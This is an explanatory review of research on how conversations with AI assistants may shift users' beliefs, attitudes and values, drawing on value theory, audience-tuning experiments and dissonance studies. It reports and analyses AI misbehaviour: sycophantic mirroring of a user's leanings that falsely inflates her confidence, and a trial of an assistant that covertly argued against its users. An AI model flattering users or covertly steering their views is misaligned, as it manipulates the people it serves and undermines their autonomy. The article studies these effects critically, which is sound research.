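# How Everyday Conversations with AI Assistants May Change Their Users' Values

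## What it means for a conversation to change someone's values

AI assistants are general-purpose chatbots that people use for everyday tasks, questions and advice. ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users in 2025, according to a figure cited in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), and some people consult assistants on decisions about work, family and relationships. Psychologists knew well before chatbots existed that putting a view into words can change the person who holds it, so whether these conversations change users' values is a question for psychology as much as for computer science. Recent studies of assistants report changes in "opinions", "moral judgments" and "values", but these terms do not always match what the researchers measured.

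Suppose a woman is offered a better-paid job four hours by train from her parents, who are both nearly eighty. Between March and September she discusses it with an assistant a dozen times, explaining her situation afresh each time: the salary, the promotion she missed two years ago, her father's bad knee, and the brother who lives closer but rarely visits. By September she has decided to go.

Several kinds of change could explain that decision. She may have changed a belief, which is something she takes to be true. For example, she may have thought in March that her father could not manage the stairs alone, then learned in June that he can. She may have changed an attitude, which is a favourable or unfavourable view of one particular thing, such as her present employer or paid home care. Her judgment of the case has certainly changed, because she now thinks that accepting this offer, this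 year, is acceptable. A value is a broad and lasting priority that guides judgments across many situations. Her values would have changed if she now gave more weight to achievement, and less to care for her family, wherever the two conflict. Most of the evidence for that would come from her judgments about other situations, such as what she thinks of a colleague who turned down a promotion to nurse a sister.

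The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) also distinguishes values from attitudes by how broadly they apply. A value such as honesty can matter at work, in sport, in politics and among friends, whereas an attitude usually concerns a specific action, object or situation.

The distinction matters because people can change a decision without changing any of their values. If the news about the stairs settled the question, the woman applied her old priorities to a new fact. Sharma and colleagues draw a similar distinction using the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead this person to believe, wrongly, that the site is degraded scrubland. It might instead leave the person's factual beliefs unchanged but push them toward the view that economic needs override environmental protection, without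 either of them mentioning it. Or the person might understand the facts and care about the forest, but send a public comment, drafted by the assistant, that misstates their position. Only the second case affects the person's judgment of what matters, and even then, one distorted judgment isn't a changed value unless it also appears in other decisions.

### Values as a ranking

Much of this research takes its idea of a value from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In *Understanding values*, Schwartz (2022) lists ten broad values that he considers likely to be universal: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. People differ mainly in how they rank them. Almost any choice serves some values at the expense of others, and the trade-off among the competing values guides the choice.

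Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, tend to favour the same choices, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Two dimensions summarise the circle. One runs from openness to change (independence, novelty) to conservation (order, security, tradition). The other runs from self-enhancement (one's own success and standing) to self-transcendence (the welfare of others). The job offer sets achievement against benevolence, which are on opposite sides of the second dimension. Schwartz also observes that people are rarely aware of their values in everyday decisions, and notice them mainly when a decision brings cherished values into conflict. A long exchange about a dilemma is therefore one of the few occasions when people put their priorities into words.

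Because the theory concerns the relative importance of values, a change in someone's values is nearly always a change in how they rank or weigh them. The woman may love her parents as much as ever, but her values have changed if she now sometimes puts ambition ahead of family, when she used to put family first.

Adults' value rankings are fairly stable but do change. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, followed 2,875 Australian adults for two years and found that the values a person ranked highest were generally the most stable. Benevolence was an exception. People who valued it most were no more stable in it than people who valued it moderately, perhaps because social norms push everyone to act kindly whatever their private ranking. Over longer periods, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are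 values stable throughout adulthood?*, found in German data that values continue to develop in adulthood, but more slowly than in youth. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, a twelve-year Dutch panel study, repeats Schwartz's list of likely causes of change, which includes upheavals such as war or economic crisis, the physical decline of ageing, and life events such as marriage, parenthood and retirement. Any effect from an assistant would have to be noticeable despite this stability and these other influences, and the woman in the example is already living through at least one such event.

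A person's long-run ranking of values differs from the values that are active while the person makes a particular judgment. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, stress that the active values respond readily to context and best predict the choice at hand. A conversation could therefore influence a decision by making one value more active for ten minutes, without changing the long-run ranking. To show that someone's values have changed in the full sense, a study needs evidence that the change holds across situations and lasts.

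### Three routes from talk to values

The woman's exchanges with the assistant contain three things that might move her priorities.

One is articulation, or putting the dilemma into her own words. Each time she explains it, she selects some reasons, drops others and arrives at a version that sounds coherent. By the sixth telling, she may have come to treat a passing complaint, "I have always put my career second," as a fact about herself. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, collect evidence from decision research that people often construct a preference when asked for it, so asking is itself an intervention. They add that choosing an option can make people value it more, most often when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. Psychologists test articulation by having people describe something to a listener, argue for a position or commit to it in public. Most of this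 work involves no AI, and its strength is that the words come from the participants themselves.

The assistant's reaction to what a user says may also affect her values. It may agree, praise, ask a question, object, or mirror her stated values by repeating them back to her. When the assistant warmly agrees with a tentative thought, the user may feel it has been confirmed, even though nobody has offered a new reason for it. Researchers test this effect by comparing assistants that differ in how readily they take the user's side. Their main concern is sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or affirm the user more than is warranted.

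Finally, the assistant adds its own facts, arguments and wording, and chooses what to mention first. Experiments on this route have an assistant steer users in a chosen direction and test whether they move that way. They include trials with persuasive chatbots and an eight-week trial of an assistant that covertly argued against its users' views. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) is another example. Despite the word "values" in its title, the study measured how people judged particular cases.

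The way a chatbot frames facts can be enough to shift people's attitudes. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 participants discussed US defence spending with chatbots that all gave the same accurate facts but framed them in terms of either pacifist or fiscally conservative values. Participants' attitudes moved in the direction the chatbot was steering when the framing matched their own values, and tended to move the opposite way when it clashed with them. The study measured changes in attitudes to this one policy, and treated participants' values only as a factor that determined the direction of those changes.

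Some experiments combine routes. When people write an essay with an assistant that favours one side, the assistant supplies arguments and phrases, but the writers choose among them and present the result as their own. If their attitudes lean toward the assistant's side afterwards, either the assistant's material or the act of writing could be the cause. Observational studies cannot vary what the assistant does. Sharma and colleagues' study of 1.5 million real conversations is good evidence of how often users hand over value-laden decisions, but it contains little evidence of what happened to users' values afterwards.

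### How a trial measures the effect

An ordinary chat involves all three routes at once, and so does the trial by Rahman and colleagues, one of the few to measure value priorities directly. They divided 200 US adults into four groups of fifty. Three groups discussed a stranger's dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had instructed the models to help people think without recommending anything or advocating any values. The fourth group read a fixed AI-written passage that restated the considerations in the dilemma. All participants then wrote advice to the stranger and completed a values questionnaire. They had done the same beforehand for another dilemma, without AI, and did so again afterwards for a third.

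The researchers assigned participants to groups at random. People who talk their troubles over with an assistant every day probably differ from people who do not, for example in loneliness or in how unsettled their lives are, and those differences could change their values without any help from the assistant. With random assignment, groups of reasonable size start out alike on average, so a later gap that is too large to be chance must come from the treatment. The researchers also needed a comparison group, because the people who only read the passage drifted a little toward personal priorities over the session too. If the researchers had looked only at the chat groups, they would have attributed that drift to the chat.

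Compared with the readers, people who had chatted with ChatGPT moved by 0.429 points toward personal priorities (openness to change and self-enhancement) and away from social ones (conservation and self-transcendence), on a questionnaire that runs from 1 to 6. Whether 0.429 is a lot depends on how widely people differ to begin with. The standard deviation, the usual measure of that spread, was 0.837 before the chats. Dividing one by the other gives the standard deviation (SD) effect:

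$$\frac{0.429}{0.837} \approx 0.51$$

If scores follow a bell curve, a rise of half an SD moves a person from the middle of the group to above about 69 percent of it. The effects for Claude and Gemini were 0.46 and 0.37 SD. Using SDs makes it possible to compare a study that used a 6-point scale with one that used a 100-point scale, but it doesn't show how long an effect lasts. This effect was brief. After the next dilemma, which people handled without AI, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between the chat groups and the readers.

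Most of the change came from participants rating self-enhancement higher, while concern for others barely fell in absolute terms. The trial does not establish how the conversations produced this change. Participants wrote advice whether or not they chatted with a model, so writing advice cannot explain the difference between the groups. However, the chat groups also typed at least five messages, received live replies and spent nearly four minutes longer on the task. The material the models added may have contributed, because each model's replies to different participants were far more alike than the participants' own messages, and giving everyone similar considerations could shift their values in the same direction. To separate these explanations, a trial would need at least a group that typed its reasoning to an assistant that gave no substantive reply.

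In longer trials, people who receive an assistant may not use it. The intention-to-treat effect is the average effect of being assigned to a treatment, counting those who never encountered it. Suppose researchers give 1,000 people an assistant that argues for thrift, and only 600 ever open it. If those 600 shift by 0.5 points and the other 400 do not shift, the intention-to-treat effect is 0.3 points. Dropping the 400 would produce a bigger number, but the 600 chose to use the assistant, and comparing them with the complete control group would bring back differences that random assignment had removed. Because it includes non-users, the intention-to-treat effect usually understates the change in those who used the assistant.

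### Telling value drift from ordinary growth

Value drift is gradual change in a person's values that builds up without the person choosing it, so a tilt that fades by the next task does not yet count. The term doesn't imply that the change is bad. In a short entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Dakara applies it to both people and AI systems and includes personal growth among its causes in people. This broad use is reasonable. A new father who comes to give security a higher priority has seldom decided to do so, and few people would say the change had harmed him.

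Lack of choice therefore does not distinguish troubling change from ordinary growth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes two better tests from philosophers of personal autonomy. The first is whether the person, on reflection, endorses the value as her own. In Harry Frankfurt's influential version, this requires a second-order desire, so an ambitious person must also want her ambition to be what moves her. The second test is historical and depends on how she came to have the value.

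The endorsement test can be too loose or too strict, depending on what "endorse" means. If endorsing a value only means admitting to it, people can "endorse" an addiction. If it means fully approving of it, the test rules out many traits that are authentically people's own but that they do not much like.

Looking at how someone's values changed can reveal problems that asking whether she endorses the change would miss. Suppose two women end up with the same ranking of priorities. One spent weekends in the new city, had a hard talk with her parents and noticed how much she had resented staying. The other talked to an assistant that warmly agreed whenever she leaned toward leaving, and would have agreed just as warmly had she leaned the other way. A sensible combined test would tell the second woman that the assistant would have agreed either way, then ask whether she still stands by her new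 priorities.

But the woman who answers in September is the one whom the conversations have already changed. Kanwal and Tran's formal version makes the difficulty easy to see. In a July 2026 version of *Constructive Alignment*, they define reflective endorsement as

$$J_{\text{refl}}(\tau) = D_{\text{refl}}(\tau; \theta_T)$$

where τ is the path that events actually took and θ_T is the person's state of preference at the end, time T. The score is high when the person at time T supports the path and low when she rejects it. An assistant that shifted θ_T far enough would thereby improve its own score. The two researchers mention alternatives, such as requiring endorsement over a stretch of time or counting later regret, and these help if the influence wears off. They do little against a change that lasts.

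Letting the earlier self decide has the opposite fault. The woman in March would probably have disliked her September priorities, but that standard would also reject much of growing up. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites the philosopher L. A. Paul on transformative experiences, which can substantially change a person's values and which an assistant mostly cannot foresee from outside. An assistant that holds its users to their present values may keep them from such experiences. In the paper's model, tying the system more tightly to people's past preferences consistently left the population worse off.

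Appealing to a higher level of reflection doesn't help either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of the endorsement test object that whatever distorted a person's values may also have distorted her opinion of them, and that checking this opinion requires another opinion, and so on without end. Defenders usually reply that the reflection must itself be free of distorting influences and have an acceptable history. For the woman with the job offer, that might mean thinking the matter over some weeks after she last raised it with the assistant, with the transcripts in front of her and a friend who disagrees. If she then regrets the change, that is strong evidence against it, because she rejects it even from her altered point of view. Her approval would be weaker evidence in its favor, because a thorough enough change would have made her approve anyway.

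## How describing something to a listener changes the speaker's own view

The woman with the job offer has a brother who lives closer to their parents but rarely visits. This could mean that he is selfish or that he is exhausted. If she expects her listener to sympathise with her, she will probably describe him as selfish. Psychologists call this audience tuning, which means shaping a message to fit what the speaker thinks the listener believes. They have also found that after speakers tune a message to an audience, their own memory and judgment can move toward what they said, which is known as the saying-is-believing effect.

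### The original procedure

E. Tory Higgins and W. S. Rholes first demonstrated the effect in 1978, and most later experiments follow their procedure. Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll (2005) used a German version in *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory*. Each participant reads a short, deliberately ambiguous essay about another student, Michael, whom the experimenter presents as a volunteer in a long research project. In one passage, quoted in *Shared Reality* (Higgins, Rossignac-Milon and Echterhoff, 2021), Michael finishes whatever he has decided to do, however long it takes, and rarely changes his mind even when he should. A reader could call him persistent or stubborn. Other passages could show him as thrifty or stingy, adventurous or reckless.

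Participants write a message describing Michael, without naming him, to a second student who knows him and will try to pick him out from a group. The second student is invented, but participants believe he is real. The experimenter mentions in passing either that this student likes Michael or that he doesn't. After ten minutes on an unrelated task, participants write down the original essay as exactly as they can. Two coders, who do not know whether a participant's listener was said to like Michael, then rate every message and every recalled essay from −5 (extremely negative) to +5 (extremely positive).

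Participants who read an essay about a person called Michael describe him more kindly to a listener who likes him. They also remember the essay as kinder to him, although everyone read the same one. Higgins and Rholes found this bias even in speakers who did not try to recall the essay until two weeks later. They found no bias in participants who knew the listener's attitude and expected to write a message but never wrote it, so knowing the attitude was not enough. Later experiments found the same bias in speakers who learned the listener's attitude only after reading the essay, so the attitude does not have to affect how they first read it.

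Echterhoff and colleagues tested recall rather than opinion because people who suspect a bias can correct an opinion more easily than a memory. They cite a 2002 experiment by Alexander Todorov in which explicitly telling participants to match the listener's attitude removed the bias from their impressions of the person but not from their memories. A biased memory would change what the woman believes. She might come to remember her brother refusing to help when he had only been slow to answer. None of the experiments in this line of research measured values.

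### What the listener has to do

The 2005 experiments tested whether writing a slanted message is enough to bias the writer. In the first, 65 students at the University of Cologne wrote messages describing Michael. Ten minutes later, the experimenter told some of them that the listener had identified him from the description, and told the others that the listener had not. The two groups had already slanted their messages to a similar degree. Among students told of a success, recall averaged 0.84 if the listener liked Michael and −0.63 if the listener disliked him, a gap of 1.23 SD. Among those told of a failure, the averages were 0.16 and 0.00.

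The second experiment, with 66 students, varied the listener instead. He was either a fellow student or a trainee from a nearby hairdressing school, whom the students saw as less like themselves. The students tuned their messages to both listeners. Their recall followed the fellow student's attitude (0.91 against −0.82), but for the trainee the gap was only 0.46 points, small enough to be due to chance. Just before the recall task, participants rated how much they trusted the listener's judgment of other people. Those who trusted it more showed more bias in their recall. Trust also seemed to explain part of the difference between the two listeners, though the statistical support for this explanation was weak.

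A third experiment, with 127 students, combined the two designs. The table shows the difference in recall between speakers whose listener liked Michael and those whose listener disliked him.

| Listener | Speaker heard that he identified Michael | Speaker heard that he did not |
|---|---|---|
| Fellow student | 1.40 SD | 0.08 SD |
| Trainee hairdresser | 0.62 SD | 0.02 SD |

The feedback result held up well. The result for in-groups and out-groups is less certain. Speakers showed nearly half as much bias with the trainee who identified Michael as with the fellow student, and the researchers could not reliably distinguish the trainee's result from zero or from the fellow student's. Each combination of conditions had only about sixteen people, so the experiment could detect large differences but would often miss moderate ones. An outsider can apparently become a credible listener by showing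 that he understood. Higgins and colleagues report later work in which German students wrote to Turkish listeners. The bias grew when the person described was also Turkish, which made the listener seem better placed to judge him, and when three listeners agreed instead of one giving an opinion alone. When both conditions were present and speakers wrote a message, the bias was the same as with a German listener.

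People often tell the same story to listeners who disagree with each other. In *Shared Reality Effects of Tuning Messages to Multiple Audiences*, Pinelli, Davachi and Higgins (2022) had 151 Columbia University students describe a man called James to one listener who liked him and another who disliked him. The students slanted each message to suit its reader. The experimenter then told them that one listener had identified James and the other had failed. Students recalled James more favorably when the listener who liked him had succeeded (averaging 0.66) than when the one who disliked him had (−0.01), whichever message they had written first. That gap is about 0.43 SD, roughly a third of the effect in the first Cologne experiment. Among the 109 students who repeated the recall task a week later, the researchers could no longer detect the gap.

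The slant of the messages did not explain what these students remembered. Pinelli and colleagues suggest that writing two opposite messages left the students uncertain, so they adopted the view of the listener who had proved reliable. But the researchers did not measure trust, and they acknowledge that the good news about one listener may instead have made his opinion come to mind more easily.

### From a memory account to shared reality

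Higgins and Rholes first explained the effect through memory. A speaker who writes "stubborn" stores that label along with the details of the essay. The details fade faster, so later recall relies increasingly on the label. On this account, everyone who writes a slanted message should end up with a slanted memory, regardless of why they wrote it or what happens afterward. The feedback experiments contradict this, because negative feedback that arrived after the message was finished removed the bias.

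Experiments from 2008 that varied the speaker's goals are even harder to explain by memory alone. The researchers paid some participants to match the listener's attitude and told others to exaggerate for fun. In the figures that Higgins and colleagues reproduce, messages for friendly and hostile listeners differed by 2.1 points in the usual procedure, 4.2 points with payment and 8.4 points when speakers wrote for fun. Speakers slanted their messages least in the usual procedure, but only that procedure biased their recall of the essay toward the listener's attitude, by about 0.9 points.

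Echterhoff, Higgins and Levine (2009), in *Shared Reality*, reject the explanation that the paid and joking speakers kept better track of the facts, because those speakers neither recalled more of the original essay nor were better at telling its statements from their own. They also reject cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's beliefs, which people can relieve by changing the beliefs. Dissonance should be greatest when a speaker has slanted a message for a listener he distrusts, or has slanted it and failed, since he then has the least justification for slanting it, but the bias was weakest in those cases.

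Their own explanation is shared reality, the sense that another mind sees a thing as one does oneself, which makes one's view of it feel confirmed. It has four conditions:

- The speaker perceives a match between inner states, such as beliefs or feelings, and not just between outward behaviours.
- Both states concern the same thing. Catching a friend's bad mood does not qualify.
- The speaker wants the match in order to understand the thing better or to be closer to the other person, and not, for example, to earn money.
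- The speaker feels that the connection has succeeded.

The wish to understand should be strongest in people who are unsure, and one experiment tested this by giving participants false feedback on how well they judged others. Participants told they judged people poorly tuned their messages more, and their recall followed their messages, while those told they judged people well showed no such effect. Stacey Sinclair, Curtis Hardin and colleagues instead varied the wish to get along. Participants' views of themselves and of African Americans moved further toward a partner's apparent views when they had more reason to want a good relationship, for instance because the partner was likeable. These experiments come closer to measuring attitudes than a recall test does, though they did not use the Michael procedure.

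The effect doesn't always require a message either. When three listeners held the same opinion, participants' recall moved toward it even if they had written nothing, and they trusted the group more than a single listener. The 2009 review concludes that the effect depends on trusting the listener's view and wanting to connect with the listener, and a message is one way to connect.

### How well the effect replicates

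Researchers have repeated the basic finding many times, usually with an invented listener and a short written essay. The review's strongest evidence for its explanation comes from meta-analyses, which combine the results of several experiments. In these, biased recall was clearly associated with trust in the listener, but not with measures of rehearsal, retrieval or source memory. The same research group carried out the meta-analyses, so they are not an independent check, and they concern the cause of the bias more than its typical size.

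Liang, Lin and Souma (2021) extended the procedure in *How Group Perception Affects What People Share and How People Feel*. They recruited 57 students in Japan and replaced Michael with a laptop that six other students had supposedly reviewed. Participants tuned their descriptions when they saw the six as a coherent group and trusted their judgment, and the tuned descriptions then shifted the participants' own impressions of the laptop. This is a change of attitude, but toward an object that few people care much about.

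Most conversations with assistants are typed, so it is useful to know whether typing changes the effect. In an experiment from Tianjin, *The Influence of Communication Modality on the "Saying-Is-Believing" Effect*, Yin and Liu (2025) had 70 students describe one person in a typed message and another face to face. Recall followed the listener's attitude in both settings. The researchers conclude that typing strengthens the bias toward a hostile listener and weakens it toward a friendly one, but their averages allow a simpler reading. After typed messages, recall lay 1.76 points from neutral for friendly listeners and 2.10 for hostile ones. Face to face, the figures were 3.17 and 0.78. If nearly everyone's recall leaned the listener's way, the gap between the friendly and hostile groups was about 3.9 points in both settings. This would mean that meeting the listener made recollections kinder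 overall, and that the listener's attitude mattered as much in writing as in person.

The 3.9-point gap is also more than twice the one in Cologne, which is a reason for caution until another laboratory finds something similar. Listeners could nod or frown in the face-to-face meetings, so the two settings differed in more than whether people could see each other. Participants also filled in questionnaires about shared reality, but their scores did not explain why recall differed between the settings.

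### Whether an assistant counts as an audience

No published experiment appears to have used an AI as the listener in this procedure. The existing results may not apply to AI assistants, because researchers routinely exclude participants who doubt that the listener is real. Pinelli and colleagues excluded 36 people for suspicion, and Yin and Liu excluded 10 of 80. Excluding them is sensible when the listener is invented, but the findings then describe people who thought they were addressing a human, while users of an assistant know they are not.

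Of these conditions, seeming to have understood is the easiest for an assistant to meet. In the second Cologne experiment, nobody received feedback, yet 64 of the 66 speakers assumed that the listener had identified Michael. People seem to assume they have been understood until they hear otherwise, and an accurate summary from an assistant gives the woman much more evidence of understanding than silence would. However, picking Michael out of a group tested whether the description fitted a real person, while a good summary shows only that the assistant has processed the woman's words.

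Speakers in the laboratory knew their listener's attitude before they began, but an assistant has no known opinion of the woman's brother, so her first message has little to tune to beyond a general expectation of sympathy. Once it replies, she can tune her next message to that reply, and she has many chances to do so over a dozen conversations. Some users do think chatbots have a point of view. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) describes a study of a humanlike chatbot called Day, in which 11 of 22 participants thought it had an agenda of its own. Two participants in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) adjusted what they told Day, but to suit the purpose of a study rather than any opinion of Day's. One chose certain answers so that Day would capture his values, and the other revealed more than usual because the research was about values.

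How much users trust the assistant's judgment will probably depend on the topic. The student in the experiments knew Michael personally, whereas the assistant knows the brother only through his sister. The assistant may seem a better judge of general questions, such as how much adult children owe their parents, and some users may take its answer as what most people think. But expertise alone might not earn that trust. In one experiment, students described an employee to either a student temp or a company board member. They tuned their messages to both, but only the temp's attitude affected their memory, and they trusted the temp more and felt closer to the temp. An assistant that seems like a companion could therefore bias its users more than one that seems like an authority.

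What people believe about a system also affects how much they trust it. *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* (MIT News) reports that researchers changed how trustworthy users found a chatbot by telling them different things about its motives. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025), however, describes a study in which people gave up questionable beliefs to the same extent whether they thought the AI was a machine or a person, perhaps because a user can assess an argument without caring who made it. When a listener agrees without giving an argument, the user has only the listener's credibility to go on, so the listener's identity should matter more.

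Some users want to get along with an AI more than others do. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) cites experiments in which people attributed more humanlike qualities to AI if they were lonely or had just been told they would probably end up alone. Some of Day's users felt guilty after taunting it. Many other exchanges are purely practical. A user who exaggerates a grievance to get a stronger complaint letter resembles the paid participants in the 2008 study, who slanted their messages heavily but whose own views didn't shift to match. Someone who asks whether she is being unfair to her brother is much more like the participants who wanted to know what Michael was like.

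The most serious objection is that a shared reality requires matching inner states. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants regarded a chatbot's empathy as a simulation, and most thought that real resonance and caring require an inner life that a chatbot could not have. If users see no mind in the assistant, they have nobody to share a reality with. But the theory depends on whether the speaker perceives a match, and that perception can be wrong. The 2009 review gives the example of a newcomer to a research laboratory who thinks her colleagues are arrogant and mistakes another newcomer's unease for agreement. She experiences a shared reality with him until he explains that he admires their colleagues.

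Users' impressions during a chat may also differ from what they tell an interviewer. Users in *Digital Companionship* (2025) found their conversations real and natural at the time, but recognised on reflection that they could not be. Day's users kept talking about what Day "wanted" even after the researchers had shown them its programmed strategies. This habit of speech proves little about what they believed, but it suggests that knowing how a chatbot works does not fully remove the impression of a listener. An assistant is therefore probably an audience for some people some of the time, mainly those who bring it a personal question and feel that it understands them.

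### What happens when an assistant returns the user's own leaning

In the laboratory, speakers moved toward the listener's attitude, but an agreeable assistant can move toward the speaker's. The woman writes that her brother "never seems to find the time". The assistant infers that she is inclined to blame him and replies that his behaviour sounds selfish. This only restates her own half-formed view more firmly, but if she takes it for an independent opinion, it will seem to her that someone else holds that view too.

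A little probability shows why this would be a mistake. Suppose she thinks it 60 percent likely that her brother is selfish and not just exhausted. A friend who knows him would agree with her 80 percent of the time if he is selfish, and 40 percent of the time if he isn't. If the friend agrees, her confidence should rise to

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.8}{0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.4} = 0.75$$

An assistant that detects her leaning and agrees 90 percent of the time in either case tells her nothing about him, and the same formula leaves her where she started:

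$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.9} = 0.60$$

If she treats the assistant's agreement like the friend's, her confidence rises to 75 percent after one conversation and 86 percent after two, without her learning anything about her brother. Because she explains her situation from scratch each time, the second reply can look like a second opinion.

Shared reality theory thus predicts that a mirroring assistant should make each user surer of the view they already leaned toward, whereas ordinary persuasion moves people toward the persuader's position. A woman who suspected exhaustion, for example, would become surer of it. These changes could cancel out across many users, in which case a trial that compared only group averages would miss them. The effect should be greatest in people who were unsure to begin with.

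This reasoning has two gaps. First, Echterhoff and colleagues stress that their 2005 experiments concern people forming a new view, and that checking a view one already holds may work differently. A tentative leaning falls between the two. Second, the nearest evidence is correlational. When pairs of strangers discussed ambiguous pictures online, those who felt more strongly that they shared the same thoughts ended up more certain of what the pictures showed, and remarks such as "I was thinking the same thing!" tended to accompany that feeling. But the pairs were not assigned to agree, so people who were confident from the start may have found agreement easier.

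Obvious copying can also destroy the effect. The 2009 review describes a girl who feels mocked rather than confirmed when her brother imitates her every movement, including the way she nods along to her favourite song. A user should likewise gain nothing from an assistant's agreement once she notices that it is only repeating her view, so mirroring would work only while she takes it for a separate judgment.

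A fairly simple experiment could refute the prediction. Researchers would ask people which way they lean about an acquaintance whose behaviour is ambiguous, and how sure they are, then have them describe the acquaintance to one of two assistants. One assistant would echo the person's leaning without adding facts or arguments. The other would show equal understanding but give both readings of the behaviour. The prediction would be wrong if people who talked to the first assistant were no more confident afterwards, and their recall no more slanted, than people who talked to the second. The researchers would need about 85 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one in the experiment with two listeners.

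The prediction could also come true through simple repetition. To test this, researchers could tell some participants afterwards that the assistant would have agreed with either reading. If the shared reality account is right, this should remove most of the bias, as did the news that the listener had failed to identify Michael. If the bias remained at full strength in people who understood and believed the explanation, repetition would be the better account. Even a clear success would not show that the user's values had changed, since the study would measure only her view of one acquaintance.

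## How arguing or publicly committing to a position changes the person who does it

In the Michael experiments, speakers slanted their descriptions without being told to. Since the 1950s, psychologists have also run experiments in which they assign people a position to argue, often one they reject, and then ask for their private opinion. People sometimes use assistants to write this kind of argument. Suppose the new employer asks the woman with the job offer to write a page on why she wants to relocate. She has real doubts about leaving her parents, but with the assistant's help she writes that she is ready to put her career first.

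### From giving a talk to telling a lie

In a 1954 study and a 1956 follow-up, Irving Janis and Bert King found that people who had to improvise a speech for a view they disagreed with moved toward that view. They moved further than people who only heard the speech or who read out a prepared text and concentrated on their delivery (both studies are summarised in Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959, *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*). Since the readers also spoke aloud, saying the words does not seem to account for the whole effect. Janis and King thought that the improvisers convinced themselves by rehearsing the case and thinking up new arguments for it. This is self-persuasion, a change in attitudes or values produced by arguments that people generate themselves.

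Leon Festinger instead explained such changes by cognitive dissonance, which people can ease by moving a belief toward what they have said. A reward or a threat reduces the dissonance, because it gives the person a reason for having spoken. In Festinger and Carlsmith's version, the total dissonance depends on

$$\frac{D}{D + C}$$

where D is the sum of the thoughts that clash with the statement and C is the sum of the thoughts that fit with it, such as the thought of being paid. To take invented numbers, if D is 4 and a small payment makes C equal to 1, the ratio is 0.8. If a large payment makes C equal to 6, the ratio is 0.4. People should therefore change their minds most when the reward is barely large enough to make them speak.

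To test this, the two researchers gave 71 male Stanford students an hour of deliberately dull work. The students spent half an hour loading and unloading a tray of spools, and another half hour turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then told some of them that a colleague had failed to turn up, and offered them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant, actually an undergraduate the researchers had hired, that the tasks had been fun. Students in a control group skipped this step. Afterwards an interviewer, who seemed to be working on an unrelated survey, asked all the students to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5.

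On average, the control group rated the tasks −0.45, students paid $20 rated them −0.05, and students paid $1 rated them +1.35. The gap between the two paid groups was about 0.70 standard deviations, in the direction Festinger had predicted. Payment likewise removed the bias in the Michael experiments.

The students paid $1 do not seem to have argued harder than those paid $20. The researchers recorded the conversations, and two raters who did not know what each student was paid scored how positive, persuasive and focused the student was. Students paid $20 scored slightly higher on every measure. This counts against self-persuasion as the cause, although the recordings would miss any reasons that students thought of but did not say.

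The way the researchers excluded participants is a bigger problem. They dropped seven of the 27 students offered $1 and four of the 24 offered $20, but nobody from the control group. The seven included two who told the undergraduate that the experiment was really boring and one who asked for her phone number so he could explain. Such people are among the least likely to have come to believe what they were paid to say. If all eleven had rated the tasks as the control group did, the paid groups' average ratings would have differed by 1.00 points instead of 1.40.

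### Why arguing might change the arguer

Later researchers mostly varied participants' freedom to refuse rather than their payment. They reminded some participants that they could refuse to write an essay against their own view, and instructed the others to write it. This procedure is called induced compliance. According to dissonance theory, people who feel free have no excuse for what they wrote, so they should change their attitudes more. The woman's attitude to moving should shift if she volunteers the relocation page and stands behind it. It should stay much the same if her employer insists on the page, because she can tell herself that she had no choice, or if the assistant writes it and she feels no responsibility for it.

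Daryl Bem proposed in the 1960s that people's actions can change their views without causing any discomfort. In his self-perception theory, people often infer what they think from what they have done, much as an observer would. An observer who hears someone praise a task for $1 will assume that he means it, but not if he was paid $20. Self-perception should matter most when a person's own view is weak or unclear. The theory predicts little change when a candidate writes a compulsory page, since almost any candidate would have written one, and little when the assistant composes it, since the page then reveals little about her. Her instructions might reveal more, since typing "make me sound more ambitious" four times gives her some evidence about what she wants.

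The third explanation develops Janis and King's idea. Someone who has to argue for one side looks for reasons to support it and neglects reasons against it. She may also trust the reasons she finds more because she thought of them herself, and she can choose the ones that suit her. On this account, writing a page should change her as much when it is required as when it is voluntary, provided she searches equally hard for reasons. If the assistant supplies the reasons, it may still persuade her as another person's argument would, but she does less to persuade herself. An assistant that asks "What draws you to this job?" and waits for three answers would therefore produce more self-persuasion than one that writes the page for her.

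The clearest difference between the explanations is that dissonance and self-perception both imply that people change more when they feel free to refuse, while biased search does not imply this.

### The replication in 39 laboratories

*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 4,898 students in 19 countries. Its design was based on a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, which had only ten people in each group and reported a very large effect of 2.40 SD. Reviewers approved the new design and the main analyses before data collection began.

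In most laboratories, students read that their university was considering a substantial rise in tuition fees. A committee supposedly had enough arguments against the rise and now wanted arguments in favour. Two groups had up to five minutes to write three short paragraphs supporting the rise. The experimenter told one of these groups that taking part was "completely up to you" and had them sign a form saying so, but simply told the other to begin. A third group, also told that taking part was up to them, wrote a neutral essay suggesting other topics for future committees to look into. In the 1983 design, the comparison group had instead argued for the view they already held. Doing so may strengthen that view, so the neutral essay was an improvement.

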